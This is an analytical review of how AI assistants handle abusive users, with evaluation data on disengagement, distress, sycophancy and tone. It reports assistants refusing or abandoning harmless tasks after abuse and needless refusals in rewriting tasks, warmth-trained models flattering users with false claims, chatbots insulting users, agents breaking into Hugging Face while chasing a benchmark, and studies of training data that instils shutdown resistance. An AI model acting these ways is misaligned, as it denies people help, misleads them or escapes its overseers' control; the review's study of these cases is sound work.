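The side cast as the aggressor was the first to calm things down in 87% of debates, and the side cast as the victim in 13%. Habib and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which they think makes a model concede when accused but leaves it free to prolong the dispute when cast as the victim. If that is right, an assistant might calm things down sooner with a user who accuses it than with one who has clearly wronged it. Abusive users often accuse the assistant while mistreating it, so a test should include insults with and without an accusation.

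Speaking order could also explain the result. According to the results section, the debate cast one side as the aggressor at the first turn, but according to the appendix, each model was told the other had insulted it. If the supposed aggressor also spoke first, it had the first chance to make peace. Swapping the speaking order while keeping the roles fixed would show how much this matters.

The opponent probably explains why the Bangla debates had a different result from the parking experiment, in which replies grew ruder. A quarrel between two models can end as soon as one concedes, whereas the drivers in the recordings kept arguing no matter what ChatGPT wrote. The Bangla study is therefore fair evidence that two models rarely keep a quarrel going, but weak evidence about how a model responds to a persistent human. Habib and colleagues acknowledge that debates between models are only a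 proxy for conversations with people. They also didn't fully check whether different annotators would give the same escalation ratings.

### Recent assistants answering for themselves

Guey and colleagues used scripted conversations in which eight recent models answered abuse as themselves, a setup well suited to measuring returned insults. The researchers coded whether the assistant withdrew, stayed available, did any work or objected to the user's tone, but not whether it insulted the user, so the study has no retaliation rate.

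Someone else could calculate a rate of returned insults, because Guey and colleagues published all the replies. Their main comparison contains 384 replies to the final, most abusive message. If coders found no insults among them, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 1% by the Wilson formula. The real uncertainty would be greater, since the 384 conversations used only eight scripts. The coders would also need a category for sarcasm, because ChatGPT often used it in the parking disputes.

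Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, tested how nine models reacted when a user kept rejecting their answers. In one version, the task was an impossible number puzzle and some rejections were aggressive, such as "WRONG! This is pathetic." A model judge rated the distress in each reply from 0 to 10, and scores of 5 or more counted as high.

Google's Gemma models showed the most distress. In conversations with seven neutral rejections, the largest Gemma model showed high distress over 70% of the time, and its average distress score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Its harsh language was about itself, for example, "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." Google's Gemini models were also self-critical. For models outside these two families, the rate of high distress was below 1%.

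The distress scale wasn't designed to detect insults to the user, so a low score can't rule them out. The wording of the replies is more informative. Even the highest-scoring replies from GPT-5.2 and OLMo were almost entirely technical, and the most Claude Sonnet 4.5 did was use interjections such as "ugh". This is moderately good evidence that these models don't snap at a user who rejects their work. The evidence is weaker for sustained abuse, because the aggressive version included only two rejections and its criticism was aimed more at the answer than at the assistant.

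The evidence from real hostile people is older. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, the chatbots mostly stayed calm, but they ran on GPT models from 2023 and 2024 with prompts written specially for those conversations. The researchers read 150 conversations, and only about 30 contained any hostility, which is too few to detect a rare failure. Even if the chatbots never returned an insult in those 30, the true rate in hostile conversations could be as high as 11%.

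### Insults without provocation

An assistant can also insult a user who has been civil. Without control conversations in which the user stays civil, a tester could mistake these unprovoked insults for reciprocity.

The best-documented case is from January 2026, when Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao insulted a user. In EyeShenzhen's (2026) translation, it asked him why he was so annoying and accused him of wasting other people's time. After checking its logs, Tencent confirmed that the user had done nothing to trigger the reply. The case is unusually strong because Tencent had the full conversation and an obvious reason to blame the user.

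Reports differ on how isolated the failure was. The Star described a single complaint and said there had been no earlier reports of Yuanbao insulting users, although tens of millions of people used it each day. TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) reports that several users shared screenshots and recordings, with phrases such as "jerk" and "can't you fix it yourself?" Several similar insults during the same kind of task would point to a common cause. Each insulting reply could still have been very improbable, as Tencent said, but requests to correct code may have made such replies much more likely than other requests did.

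The evidence is thinner for a better-known case, in which Google's Gemini insulted a user and wished him dead in November 2024. Копылова mentions the incident in passing in *Почему мы унижаем чат-ботов и чем это опасно для нас самих*, an article about why people are rude to chatbots. She doesn't describe what the user had written before, so her account can't establish that the reply was unprovoked. She also points out that the news covers chatbots cursing users but not users cursing chatbots. Press reports therefore prove that such replies occur, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many conversations went normally.

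### Whether training can remove the conflict

Tantucci and Culpeper argue that developers can't fully reconcile imitating people with staying polite. Ideas of bad behaviour differ between cultures and situations, so no single set of values will fit everywhere. A machine that learns by imitating people will also reproduce their conflicts as well as their cooperation. Tantucci and Culpeper call preventing this tension altogether "perhaps a utopian goal" and want an open debate about its risks.

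The variety of human values is a difficulty for a general-purpose assistant, but it matters less for plain insults. Tern can stop its bot from calling customers idiots without settling what counts as rude in every culture. The argument from imitation is stronger, but imitating people doesn't have to mean retaliating. People answer insults in many ways, and a model that writes like a patient complaints clerk is also imitating a person. The reciprocity principle also allows for someone who refuses to hit back.

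Post-training heavily influences which kind of person the model resembles. Soligo and colleagues had models from three families continue the same partly written replies, before and after post-training. Before post-training, the families expressed similar amounts of distress. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. When the opening text was neutral, 2% of Gemma's continuations showed high distress before post-training and 6% did after, compared with none from post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

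Further training with direct preference optimisation, on 280 pairs of calm and distressed replies, cut Gemma's high-distress responses from 35% to 0.3%. All the pairs came from number puzzles, yet the improvement carried over to other questions, longer conversations and different user tones. When the model was simply asked to stay calm, 10.5% of its replies still showed high distress. These results concern distress and not insults, but they suggest that human-like reactions to hostility need not survive training often enough to cause trouble.

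A developer can make returned insults very rare but can't guarantee that none will occur. Reward training leaves some probability on any reply that the starting model could produce, and hostile text makes an insulting reply more likely.

Later training might also bring the insults back. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues built an automated search for training sets that look ordinary but give a model an unwanted habit, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. The sets typically had only about 150 examples. To test a set, they fine-tuned a model on it and checked whether the habit had become more common.

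Machine-learning researchers who tried to predict these side effects from the training data were right in only 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same sets. Ye and colleagues were deliberately looking for harmful sets, so their collection of 6,575 doesn't show how often a company would create one by accident. But if returned insults can arise in the same way, a company can't rule them out by reading its new examples. It should rerun the hostile conversations after each round of fine-tuning, even if every new example is polite.

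## Deciding whether to keep helping an abusive user

A company whose assistant never returns an insult still has to decide how long the assistant should keep helping an abusive user. For example, the user whose script prints zero has called the assistant a worthless pile of junk, and their next few messages are just as abusive but still ask for a fix.

| Option | Sample reply | What happens to the task |
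|---|---|---|
| Carry on | "That fix missed the cause. The column holds text, so convert each entry to a number before adding." | It moves forward |
| Set a boundary and carry on | "Please stop insulting me. The column holds text, so convert each entry to a number before adding." | It moves forward |
| Soft withdrawal | "I'm going to pause here. When you're ready to go on without the insults, send me the file and I'll look again." | It stops, but the user knows how to restart it |
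| Hard disengagement | "I won't be continuing with this." | It stops, and the reply offers no way to restart it |
| Closure by the product | The app shows "This chat has ended. You can start a new one" and switches off the text box. | It stops in this chat, whatever the user types |

Guey and colleagues distinguish *soft withdrawal*, in which the assistant steps back from the task but states a way to resume, from *hard disengagement*, in which it says unconditionally that it will not continue and offers no way to resume. They apply the second term strictly. "I'll leave it here, but you can open a new chat" is soft withdrawal because it offers a way to resume, and "I'll go on if the insults stop" is not hard disengagement because it sets a condition for continuing.

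They also recorded whether each reply offered further help, did any of the work and set a boundary. A reply can do some of these without the others. For example, "I can help when you're ready" offers help but does none of the work, so the script still prints zero.

### What eight assistants did

Guey and colleagues wrote eight scripts, two each for coding, factual questions, planning and writing, and prepared them in English and Chinese. In each script, the user starts with a neutral request and escalates with each message, to frustration, an insult, personal abuse and then sustained abuse. The researchers ran every version three times, so each model had 48 conversations. They added no system prompt of their own. Three judge models, none from a company whose model was being tested, labelled every reply, and the researchers used the majority label.

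The table shows how many of each model's 48 replies to the last and most abusive message received each label. A reply can have several labels.

| Model | Did some work on a task | Offered further help | Set a boundary | Soft withdrawal | Hard disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 44 | 48 | 36 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 40 | 36 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Max | 16 | 24 | 18 | 17 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 21 | 11 | 11 | 15 |
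| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 25 | 7 | 12 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 48 | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 48 | 47 | 42 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 15 | 0 | 12 | 24 |

Most of these assistants stopped working on a harmless task by the user's third abusive message. The assistants other than Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did some work in only 60 of 288 replies (21%). Claude Fable 5 did some work in only 7 replies, though it always offered further help. It never disengaged outright, so a test that counted only outright disengagement would have given it a perfect score.

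Grok 4.5 shows that a model can object to abuse and still keep helping. Of its 48 replies, 36 set a boundary and 44 did some of the work, so at least 32 did both. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at the other extreme, tended to end the conversation with a short, courteous sentence such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", and never mentioned the user's tone.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never disengaged, but its later GPT-5.6 Sol did so in nearly a third of conversations. A developer's general approach to tone is therefore a poor guide to what a particular model will do, and a company that upgrades without retesting could miss a change like this.

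The differences between models are too large to be due to chance. In 100,000 random shuffles of the model labels within matched conversations, hard disengagement never varied as much between models as it did in the real data. Gemini also had the highest rate, at 45% to 57%, whichever script was left out. But each model's rate comes from only 48 conversations, so it is imprecise. A count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and Gemini's count of 24 is compatible with anything from 36% to 64%.

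Language made little difference overall, with 30 hard disengagements in 192 English conversations and 32 in 192 Chinese ones, though some models disengaged more often in English and others in Chinese. Timing mattered much more. Hard disengagement never appeared in the first three replies. It appeared four times in the fourth reply and 62 times in the fifth. The scripts end there, so it is unknown whether the rate would have kept rising.

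The soft-withdrawal column is less reliable than the others. Two people coded the late replies of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and they agreed less on soft withdrawal (a kappa of 0.69) than on hard disengagement (0.82). The judge models also matched the human labels less closely on soft withdrawal. This may be because an assistant sometimes says it is stepping back while still fixing the script, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as withdrawal. Grok had 14 soft withdrawals and 44 replies that did some work, so at least 10 of its replies must have done both.

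Two scripts also had a version in which the user was frustrated but never insulting. On these scripts, hard disengagement occurred in 11 of 96 abusive conversations and 1 of 64 frustrated ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but the versions differed in too many other ways to show that personal abuse, rather than complaining, made the models leave.

Two other features of the design limit what a company can conclude from the study. The judges saw only the last message and the reply, so a reply they counted as "some work" could be wrong or have little to do with the original request. A bot with a system prompt like Tern's, which tells it to give rude customers the same help as anyone else, might behave quite differently.

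### What the replies do to the user

The scripts were fixed, so they can't show whether any of these responses makes people less abusive. The most direct evidence comes from a voice assistant in 2020, before chatbots ran on today's language models. *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) reports an experiment in a chatbot that people reached by saying "let's chat" to Amazon's Alexa. Over three months, the experiment collected 13,276 conversations in which the user said something offensive.

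The chatbot recognised offensive messages by checking for 500 common remarks and variations on them. It then used scripted replies that followed one strategy for the rest of the conversation. The researchers counted how often users offended again and how many turns passed before they did.

| Strategy | Users who offended again | Average turns until they did |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the topic ("I'd rather not talk about that") | 92% | 1.0 |
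| Decline, using the user's name | 94% | 1.0 |
| Ask "Why did you say that?" | 95% | 1.1 |
| Ask why, using the user's name | 95% | 1.3 |
| Decline, then change the subject | 47% | 7.3 |
| Decline with the user's name, then change the subject | 41% | 8.6 |
| Say the remark was inappropriate, then change the subject | 47% | 6.8 |
| Sympathise with the user's wish to discuss it, then change the subject | 43% | 6.7 |

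Changing the subject, usually with a question such as "So, who's your favorite musician?", halved the rate of repeat offences. The true effect may be larger, because users who didn't offend again after a change of subject stayed for about 13 more turns, which gave them many more chances to do so. Asking users why they had said something mostly led to more offensive messages.

For boundary setting, the useful comparison is between declining and pointing out that the remark was inappropriate. When the chatbot changed the subject after either response, the rates were almost identical, so objecting neither provoked people nor improved their behaviour. Sympathy did about 3.5 points better than declining, but the researchers made so many comparisons that a difference this small isn't convincing. The benefit of using a name is also a little uncertain, because the chatbot could do that only with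 people who had volunteered one.

This was a chat for entertainment, and more than half of the offensive remarks were sexual. A customer who is angry about a parcel doesn't want a new topic, so the nearest equivalent to changing the subject is probably moving to the next step in the task. Unlike "I'd rather not talk about that", a reply such as "I've opened a claim. What's your postcode?" gives the customer something to answer other than the insult.

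Li and colleagues were uneasy about their own result because Alexa had a female voice by default, and they worried that a bot which smoothly changes the subject teaches people that sexual abuse of women will pass without comment. That worry is a reason to set a boundary even where it has no measurable effect on the conversation. They couldn't test whether withdrawing works, because the competition that hosted their chatbot required them to keep customers satisfied.

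*Taming Toxic Talk* looked for longer-lasting effects on people who had been toxic to others. With help from moderators of seven large Reddit communities, the researchers invited users to talk to a chatbot after moderators or moderation software had removed one of their comments and the comment had also scored highly on Perspective. Of the 893 who agreed, some were randomly assigned to a control group and had no conversation. The rest talked to chatbots built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

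In the first round, the chatbots asked about the removed comment, and the researchers told some of them to tell stories or cite the community's rules. Participants often found the chatbots condescending. In the second round, the researchers made the chatbots more casual and had them open with a broader question, such as what makes an online conversation productive. Signs of self-reflection rose from 12% of conversations to 34%, while hostility fell. These changes can't all be attributed to the softer manner, because the invitation also changed and only 9% of the people invited took part, compared with 20% in the first round, so the second group may simply have been easier to talk to.

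The researchers then compared participants' behaviour in the four weeks before and after the removed comment. Compared with the control group, neither the average toxicity of their comments nor the share of toxic comments changed significantly. Moderators were about as likely to remove another comment, and in the second round Reddit was about as likely to suspend the account. Even people who had spoken thoughtfully about their behaviour showed no clear improvement.

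A well-chosen reply can therefore change how a user behaves for the next few minutes, but there is no good evidence that the change lasts. That weakens the case for withdrawing help to teach users manners, which neither study tested. A company that wants its assistant to stop helping abusive users should have some other reason.

### Letting the model end the chat

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced in August that these models could close a chat in the company's consumer apps, out of concern for their possible welfare. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but that letting it leave a potentially distressing conversation was an easy precaution. In Anthropic's pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks, apparent distress with users who sought harmful content, and a tendency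 to end such conversations in simulations when it could. These reactions mostly occurred when users persisted after repeated refusals.

Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic tells it not to do so if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can't add to a closed chat, but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

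Apart from any concern for the model's welfare, letting users edit an early message lowers the risk of a toxic reply because it removes the later insults from the model's context, and the user has to retype only a little.

Claude's feature for ending abusive chats seems hard to trigger. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes one attempt to trigger it, in which the model kept chatting. One attempt is weak evidence, but little else is available. Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (2026) reports that Anthropic hasn't published figures on how often Claude ends a chat.

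In October 2026 Anthropic went further and announced a rule for users in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Since 12 November, its *Usage Policy* has forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Goa quotes the company as saying the rule covers only extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The rule exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, testing and research.

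An angry customer is safe by that standard, because someone who wants a parcel has a discernible purpose, however they speak to the bot. The rule still matters to a firm like Tern if its bot runs on Claude, because the policy also covers the end users of other companies' products.

What happens to a person who breaks the rule is less clear. Goa describes the existing chat-ending tool as the means of enforcement, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that Claude may end extreme conversations on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, its coding tool. But the policy's general terms also let Anthropic warn users, limit their access or suspend their accounts. Losing an account is a much heavier penalty than losing a chat, and the exemptions leave much to judgment, since one reader might see a long, nasty role-play as a dark creative theme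 and another might see it as needless cruelty.

### The objection to protecting models

The ban drew a backlash. *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes arguments over user control and whether software should be treated like a person. The most developed case against Anthropic's approach came earlier, in September, when Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AIs don't feel or suffer and that developers mustn't train them to act as if they did.

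Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that calls Claude's moral status uncertain. Suleyman argues in part that when Claude expresses this uncertainty, it is only repeating what its makers taught it. He adds that Anthropic encourages human-like qualities in Claude, which make it seem to have a self that needs protection. He also says that consciousness probably depends on biology.

The point about circularity is good. Goa reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gives itself a 15% to 20% chance of being conscious, and it's hard to see what anyone could learn from that number. The same doubt applies to the distress that Anthropic saw in Claude Opus 4. Those tests came before the January 2026 constitution that Suleyman criticises, but a model can also learn the language of distress from earlier training or from human writing. His claim about biology is more contestable. He concedes that the science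 of consciousness isn't settled, which is close to Anthropic's reason for caution.

Anthropic's reasoning works like insurance. If p is the probability that a model can be harmed, b the good that a precaution would then do and c its cost, the precaution is worth taking when

p × b > c.

Anthropic doesn't need a large p, because it thinks c is very small. Suleyman puts p at practically nothing. He also thinks c is large, because a model trained to believe that it may have rights could resist human control. He points to the July 2026 incident in which a large group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had imprisoned them.

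That is a thought experiment, and the incident doesn't settle the matter. As he tells it, the agents got out of control because they were chasing a benchmark score, without any belief about their rights. Such a belief might have made things worse, but nobody has shown that it would.

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026), Suleyman objects to giving Claude's welfare a place in its training, and says that Microsoft won't adopt comparable measures. His objection applies mainly when the model itself decides to leave a chat for its own sake. A company that agreed with him could still have its app close a chat after, say, 30 abusive messages, to save computing costs or protect the staff who read the logs, without telling the model anything about its own interests.

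### The person who loses help

Another objection would apply even if everyone agreed about consciousness. People are often abusive because something has gone wrong, and they may need help more than a polite user does. Suppose a customer calls Tern's bot a heap of junk because their missing parcel contains their father's heart tablets. They need to know where the parcel is, and a bot that waits for them to calm down before helping could delay the tablets.

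Some people in *Taming Toxic Talk* linked their hostility to distress. One wrote "I'm lonely and have no one to talk to", and explained that their pent-up anger and sadness came out in replies to dismissive strangers online. A chatbot that withdrew from this person would repeat the kind of dismissal that provoked them.

Anthropic's exception for people at imminent risk covers the worst cases only if the model recognises them. If 300 of 10,000 abusive users are in danger and the model detects 90% of those 300, it would treat the other 30 as ordinary abusers. The exception also doesn't clearly cover the customer with the tablets, who hasn't threatened to harm anyone.

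Anthropic intends chats to be closed only in rare, extreme cases. The withdrawals of help that Guey and colleagues recorded came after three abusive messages, long before Anthropic would call a case extreme, and left people without an answer to a harmless question. For most users, a reply that withholds help is probably a bigger obstacle than a closed chat.

Automatic closure adds the risk of punishing users who weren't abusive. At the rate of mistreatment that Zeng and colleagues estimated, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of only 46%, so a rule that closed the chat at the first flag would be wrong more often than right. Waiting for three flags removes most random errors but does much less to protect someone whose dialect the classifier flags every time.

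There are still reasons to end an abusive conversation eventually. Human staff may have to take over with a customer who has spent half an hour abusing the bot. Some conversations also contain only abuse, so ending them deprives nobody of help.

### Choosing by severity and setting

Whether to keep helping an abusive user usually depends on whether the user still has a task that the assistant could finish. If so, the assistant should normally finish it. It can set a boundary in one sentence, which may be worth doing where staff take over chats or where silence would look like approval, but the company shouldn't expect this to reduce the abuse.

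Hard disengagement is the most difficult option to defend. If the text box still works, the model saying "I won't be continuing with this" isn't quite true, because the user's next message will still get a reply. A company that wants a chat to end should have the product close it, tell the user plainly that it is closed, and keep any claim number or draft where the user can find it.

Hatred of other people needs separate treatment because users may take a model's silence for agreement. *Decoding Hate* (Piot and Parapar, 2025) tested a set of older models on more than 26,000 hateful sentences. OpenAI's models mostly argued back, while Google's Gemini Pro mostly refused to engage, and the paper leaves open which is better. Those messages contained no task, so a refusal didn't deprive the user of help. A delivery bot has a task to complete, so a sentence of disagreement followed by the claim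 form seems better than a refusal.

The setting matters because a tenant with a broken boiler, unlike a shopper, may have no other way to get help. The table applies these judgments. If several rows fit, the company should follow the lowest one.

| What the user does | Shop or delivery bot | Benefits office or repair line | General or coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swears at the situation | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |
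| Insults the assistant once or twice | Carry on without comment | Carry on without comment | Carry on, with a short boundary if the company wants one |
| Keeps up the abuse but still has a task | Carry on, with one boundary if staff may take over | Carry on and offer a person | Set one boundary and carry on |
| Keeps up the abuse with no task left | Soft withdrawal, then closure, with the claim number on screen | Soft withdrawal, but leave the chat open | Soft withdrawal, then closure as a last resort, with a new chat available at once |
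| Expresses hatred of other people | Disagree in a sentence and finish the task | Disagree in a sentence and finish the task | Disagree in a sentence and finish any harmless task |
| Threatens a person | Alert safety staff and finish only what is safe | Pass the chat to trained staff | Refuse to help with the threat and follow the company's safety procedure |
| Seems at risk of self-harm | Keep the chat open, give emergency contacts and alert staff | Keep the chat open and bring in a person at once | Keep the chat open and give emergency contacts |

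## Checking what politeness costs in accuracy and help

An assistant that stays civil and keeps working can still give a bad answer. Suppose a Tern customer writes, "Your site promises a refund after two days, so where's mine?" when the site makes no such promise. The reply "You're absolutely right, and I'm so sorry. Your refund is on its way" would get a toxicity score near zero, but it would be false, and the customer will be angrier when no money arrives.

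Toxicity tests miss polite but false replies because they never compare the reply with the facts. Training for a pleasant tone can make such replies more likely. Raters who like pleasant replies may also like replies that agree with them, apologise a lot or avoid an awkward subject, and a reward model learns all these preferences together. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes sycophancy as helpfulness taken too far, since assuming that the user is right makes a reply seem more helpful. It cites research in which models became much worse at simple arithmetic after a user claimed that 1 + 1 = 956446.

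### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured how training for warmth affects accuracy in five models: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer. The instructions, which appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), told GPT-4o to keep every fact while adding empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the warm replies and compared it with the original on questions with checkable answers.

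| Test | What it covers | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 points |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 points, a large increase given that the original models' rates ranged from only 4% to 35%. The abstract gives 10 to 30 points, well above the average for any of the four tests. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives an example. Most models will respond that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm one might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

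The accuracy gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Anger did not significantly change the gap, so a warm model is probably no less reliable with an angry customer than with a calm one. However, the experiment tested single angry sentences, not sustained abuse.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning itself caused the loss of accuracy by training the three largest models on the same conversations with "cold" replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. A policy like Tern's, which calls for short, plain sentences and a single apology, is closer to the cold style than to the warm one, so that kind of civility may not reduce accuracy.

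Standard tests would have missed most of the harm. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test MMLU. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

### Whether warmth is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data caused much of the decline. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and fine-tuned each of three models of about 8 billion parameters twice, once on the original replies and once on warm rewrites. The table averages their results over the three models.

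| Test | Correct before fine-tuning | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Accuracy fell by about the same amount whether or not the replies were warm. For small models, this is good evidence that fine-tuning on old chat logs lowers accuracy by itself.

The study by Shi and colleagues doesn't refute the result for larger models. The cold control covered only models with at least 32 billion parameters, and small models may forget more during any fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, and they turned TruthfulQA and MedQA into multiple-choice tests, which give a warm model little chance to soften a correction. In their sycophancy test, the models resisted the user's opinion only about 4% to 6% of the time even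 before fine-tuning, so warmth could hardly make them worse. The most useful comparison would be to train the larger models on the original, unrewritten replies, which nobody has done yet.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues is less favourable to warmth. They trained the same three models on tasks similar to the tests, using either warm replies throughout or a tone suited to the request: direct for mathematics, firm for users seeking agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm models scored 27%, 22% and 55%, compared with 42%, 51% and 62% for the models with a varied tone. The test has only 125 questions, but the varied tone scored higher in all three models.

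The same idea can work in a system prompt. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%. A prompt that asked for warmth about feelings and directness about facts produced its best score on that test. The effect of asking for warmth varies between models. The uniformly warm prompt raised Llama 8B's score on a mathematics test from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed instructions led the model to reason.

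### Whether a rude user gets a worse answer

The user's tone could also affect accuracy. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions with openings that ranged from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "Hey gofer, figure this out." It reported that accuracy rose from 80.8% with very polite wording to 84.8% with very rude wording.

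The advantage of rudeness almost disappeared when Dobariya and Kumar tested GPT-4o again in their follow-up, also called *Mind Your Tone* (2026), and in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026).

| Experiment with GPT-4o | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, 2025 | 80.8% | 82.2% | 84.8% |
| The 50 questions again, February 2026 | 82.2% | 80.4% | 82.6% |
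| 570 questions, answer only | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| 570 questions, with step-by-step reasoning | 88.5% | 87.8% | 88.2% |

The original four-point gap amounts to two questions out of 50. Dobariya and Kumar found it statistically significant by comparing ten runs, but every run used the same questions, so the result may not hold for other questions.

A better test looks at the difference for each question. Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, use the 95% interval

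Δ ± t × s / √N,

where Δ is the average difference in accuracy between two tones, s is the standard deviation of the differences, N is the number of questions and t is about 2. If two of 50 questions changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, Δ would be 4 points and the interval would run from −1.6 to 9.6. The data would then be compatible with no effect.

Cai and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions, using insults from the first Penn State study. Very rude wording usually did slightly worse than polite or neutral wording. But only four of their 54 comparisons within single subjects were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three. Llama showed the clearest effect, scoring 1.9 points lower on humanities questions when the user was very rude instead of neutral.

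Extreme wording can affect accuracy more. In the 570-question experiment without reasoning, GPT-5-nano scored 82.4% with neutral wording, 78.0% with very rude wording and 71.2% when the user threatened to destroy it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fell from 70.9% to 67.0% with very rude wording, 64.2% with threats and 60.5% with heavy flattery, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better when threatened. When Kumar and Dobariya told the models to reason step by step, each model's accuracy varied by no more than 3 points between tones. They also reworded the threats and flattery, so reasoning may not fully explain the smaller differences.

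The choice of insult might explain some older results. In an earlier study by Yin and colleagues, rudeness lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Dobariya and Kumar, whose own rudest wording was milder, note that the earlier study included the line "Answer this question you scumbag!"

Studies also differ in what they count as a good answer. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, scored 22,500 replies from five models and found that polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11%. The best tone was courteous or direct in English, deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish. The study's eight measures include clarity, readability and low toxicity but not correctness, so a reply could score higher because it was more pleasant.

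In the larger experiments, ordinary insults changed a model's accuracy by less than 5 points, and often by less than 2. The biggest changes were drops in accuracy. All these experiments used models that are small or old by late-2026 standards, and most added one rude sentence to an exam question. They provide little evidence of how a model performs after a customer has been abusive for ten turns.

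### Tone and computing cost

Kumar and Dobariya also counted the tokens in each reply, because customers usually pay by the token. The gap between the longest and shortest average replies was 67 tokens for GPT-4o and 974 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The Gemini gap, which is 44.3% of that model's longest average, became the headline result.

It came from comparing polite wording with neutral wording, though, not rude wording. Flash Lite used 2,195 tokens after polite wording, 1,652 after rude wording and 1,222 after neutral wording. In *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Kumar as saying that rude and threatening language produces shorter replies. That holds for GPT-4o, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its longest replies after threats.

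The wording differed in more than tone. The rude version told the model not to "give any extra text", and the neutral version asked for a single letter, while the polite version asked it to evaluate the question carefully. So the experiment may have measured the effect of asking for brevity as much as the effect of politeness. Mehta and colleagues cite simulated cooking conversations in which impolite users received wordy, inefficient replies. A company that wants to save money could ask for short replies in its system prompt.

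### Refusals caused by angry wording

A model trained to avoid toxic language may refuse a harmless request because it contains such language. For example, an assistant might refuse to help a manager reword an angry complaint before forwarding it.

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested a harder version of this task by asking nine models, most of them now old, to remove the toxicity from abusive posts while keeping the meaning. Depending on the model and the collection of posts, 2.7% to 32.5% of replies were refusals or contained needless moralising. Posts about nationality, religion and politics were the most over-represented among the refusals.

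Swearing seems to matter less than hatred in whether models refuse to rewrite a post. Only about a fifth of the refused posts in one collection contained swear words, and about half in another. These shares would be more informative if compared with those for posts that the models agreed to rewrite. Im and colleagues also cut the refusal rate from 11.8% to 1.1% by translating the English posts into Chinese, cleaning them up and translating them back.

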